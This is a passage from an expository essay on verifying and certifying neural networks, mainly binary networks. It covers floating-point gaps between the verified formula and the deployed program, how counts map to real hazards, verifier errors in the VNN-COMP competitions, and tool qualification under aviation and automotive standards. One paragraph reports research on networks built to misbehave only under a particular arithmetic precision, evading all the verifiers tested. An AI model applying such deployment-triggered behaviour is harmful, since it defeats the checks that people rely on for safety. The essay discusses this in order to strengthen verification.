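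The model checker Kind 2, which tests whether every reachable state of a system satisfies a property, does something similar. *Proof Certificates* describes two sorts of Kind 2 certificates, one of which concerns the translation of the user's model into logic. To produce it, Kind 2 proves that its own translation behaves the same way as that of another tool, JKind. No counting tool for neural networks seems to have a comparable feature.

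### From the formula to the deployed program

The deployed program may also compute something different from the mathematical network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that verifiers analyze a network using exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations matters. In double precision, with rounding toward minus infinity, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The number format matters too, since $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

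An attacker can use sums like these to trigger misbehavior in a network. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behavior accordingly. Such a network is harmless in exact arithmetic and misbehaves only in a particular deployment environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

BNNs avoid most of this, because a neuron adds up a few hundred bits and the sum is the same in any order. As Yang and colleagues note, the formulation of a BNN contains no floating-point arithmetic. But the deployed program must also compute with integers. Suppose a neuron's trained threshold is 2.00000001. The encoder correctly rounds it up to 3. A program that keeps the threshold in single precision stores it as exactly 2, because the format can't represent the difference, so the neuron fires with two true inputs rather than the required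 three. The simplest fix is to deploy the formula's whole-number thresholds.

Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound, as a possible way to verify what a deployed network really computes. This would suit quantized networks, which future certified counters may handle.

### From the property to the hazard

The share of violating inputs can be read as the probability of a violation only if all inputs in the region are equally likely, which is rarely true of real disturbances. In the invented case, 97% of the region consists of inputs with exactly three changed bits. But if hardware faults flip each bit independently with probability 0.001, they flip a single bit far more often than three.

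Two networks with the same exact, perfectly certified count of 1,984 violations can have very different probabilities that a fault causes a wrong label. If every violation has three changed bits, the probability is about 1.8 in a million. If the violations include all 100 inputs with a single changed bit, any single-bit fault causes a wrong label, and the probability is about 9%, roughly 50,000 times as high.

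Separate counts for each distance would solve this problem. The team can run the network on the 100 inputs with one changed bit and the 4,950 with two, which leaves only one region to count. A weighted count, in which likely inputs contribute more, is another option, but the theorem about CertCheck covers only unweighted counts.

A count is also the wrong measure if the hazard is an attacker. An attacker searches for violating inputs rather than drawing inputs at random, so a single one may be enough. The useful result in this case is a proof that no violating input exists.

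The choice of reference images also matters, because the 5% failure probability in the example covers only mistakes in counting around these twenty images. The network may behave worse around other images.

### Wrong answers in the verification competition

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives some idea of how often sophisticated verifiers are wrong. Its tools answer yes-or-no questions, mostly about networks with real-valued weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect results for eight of the thirteen tools in the main track, including cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample.

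| Tool | Instances solved | Incorrect, or without a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN, the winner | 3,164 | 1 |

Agate's developer describes it as an early version, so its result is not representative. Together, the other twelve tools gave 180 incorrect results and solved 24,126 instances, a ratio of about 0.7%.

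The true rate could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that violates the property, so a false claim of robustness is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. Five tools had no recorded errors, which means only that no competitor refuted any of their answers. One of them was the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI model write much of the code.

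The number of incorrect results recorded the previous year depended on how an error was defined. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers scored the results twice. They recorded 62 incorrect results when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The number rose because the tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted claims of robustness.

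Most of that difference comes from using floating-point instead of exact arithmetic, and a certificate about the exact network would not have removed it. Under the organisers' new rule for 2026, a counterexample that needs a small tolerance on the output still earns its finder full points but no longer counts against tools that claimed robustness.

Both competition reports list UNSAT proofs from every solver as a longer-term goal. The verifier Marabou can already produce them for ordinary networks, using the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For example, $x \ge 3$ and $-x \ge -2$ add up to $0 \ge 1$. The proof supplies the weights, so the checker only has to compute the weighted sum and confirm that it is a contradiction.

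Marabou's own proof checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so it can make rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) reimplemented the checker in Imandra, a programming language and prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the Farkas lemma. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, although Yang and colleagues wrote in the same year that no fully verified one existed. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* also warns that newer solvers with probabilistic guarantees will soon face the same lack of certificates. For BNN counts, ApproxMCCert-BNN already writes certificates, and CertCheck-BNN checks them.

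### Qualifying the checker instead of the counter

Regulated industries have their own rules for trusting software tools. In civil aviation, DO-178C covers airborne software, its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, and DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means producing documented evidence that a tool is dependable enough for its purpose. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, qualification is generally necessary when a tool helps create evidence for certification. DO-330 can also apply outside airborne software, according to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*.

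The main reason to qualify a tool is that nobody verifies its output. With certificates, a checker verifies every answer, so the question is whether a company could qualify only the small checker and not the large solver.

*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) reports two case studies of this, carried out for NASA between 2014 and 2016 with Kind 2 as the example. One produced a complete qualification package for Kind 2. In the other, Kind 2 wrote proof certificates for a qualified checker to verify. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues) presents this second study as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. The qualification was simulated, so it doesn't show that an aviation authority would accept the approach for a real aircraft. The slides *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the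 Qualification of Formal Method Tools* describe certificates more cautiously, as a supplement to traditional qualification that meets some of the objectives in DO-330.

How much evidence a tool needs also depends on how the company wants to use its result. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that under the standard's criterion 3, a company claims credit only for what the tool directly verifies, while under criterion 2 it also claims credit for other objectives. A company that used a certified count only as a robustness result would presumably fall under criterion 3. If it also used the count to justify running fewer tests, criterion 2 would probably apply.

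Running two different counters and comparing the results may not remove the need for qualification. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative to qualification, but Frédéric Pothon notes that it does not define the effect of using them, and that certification authorities may give different answers. The same uncertainty would apply to two independent encoders.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has a comparable scheme. A company rates each tool by whether a malfunction could introduce or overlook an error, and by how likely the development process is to prevent or detect the malfunction. If detection is very likely, the tool gets the lowest of three levels and needs no qualification. A verified checker would be a good reason to give a counter that level.

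Unlike Kind 2's checker, CertCheck would need a qualification plan that treats $\delta$ as part of the specified behavior and justifies its value, because an approximate count can be wrong even if every program works correctly. CertCheck is otherwise easy to audit, because an auditor who has the formula, the random bits, the certificate and the UNSAT proofs can repeat the check without running the counter.

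### Whether to require certificates

There is a good case for requiring a certificate whenever a safety argument cites a count. The people who read the argument usually did not run the counter, and the company that did benefits from a low number. The competition results show that mature tools from competent teams still give wrong answers. Requiring certificates would also lose few results for BNNs of the size in the benchmark.

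The case against requiring certified counts is that the effort would do more good elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the bugs in ApproxMC and its solver made a published count wrong, whereas the choice of property changed the risk in the fault example by a factor of 50,000. Certified counters also handle only small networks and simple properties, so a requirement could lead a team to choose a property because they can get a certificate for it, even if another property describes the hazard better.

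Which side is right depends mostly on how rare the violations are. If they are common, a few thousand random tests on the deployed program check both the number and the encoding, and a certificate adds little. If they are very rare, no feasible number of tests would reveal a wrong count, and a certificate is the best available evidence for the number. But the tests would also fail to reveal violations that the formula leaves out. A regulator who requires certificates for rare violations should therefore also require a proof about the encoding, such as an encoding lemma or an equivalence proof for two encoders.

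Computing time is a weak argument against certificates in either case. Checking twenty counts at $\delta = 0.0025$ takes about a day of computing, while finding out which bits real faults flip, and how often, could take an engineering team months.
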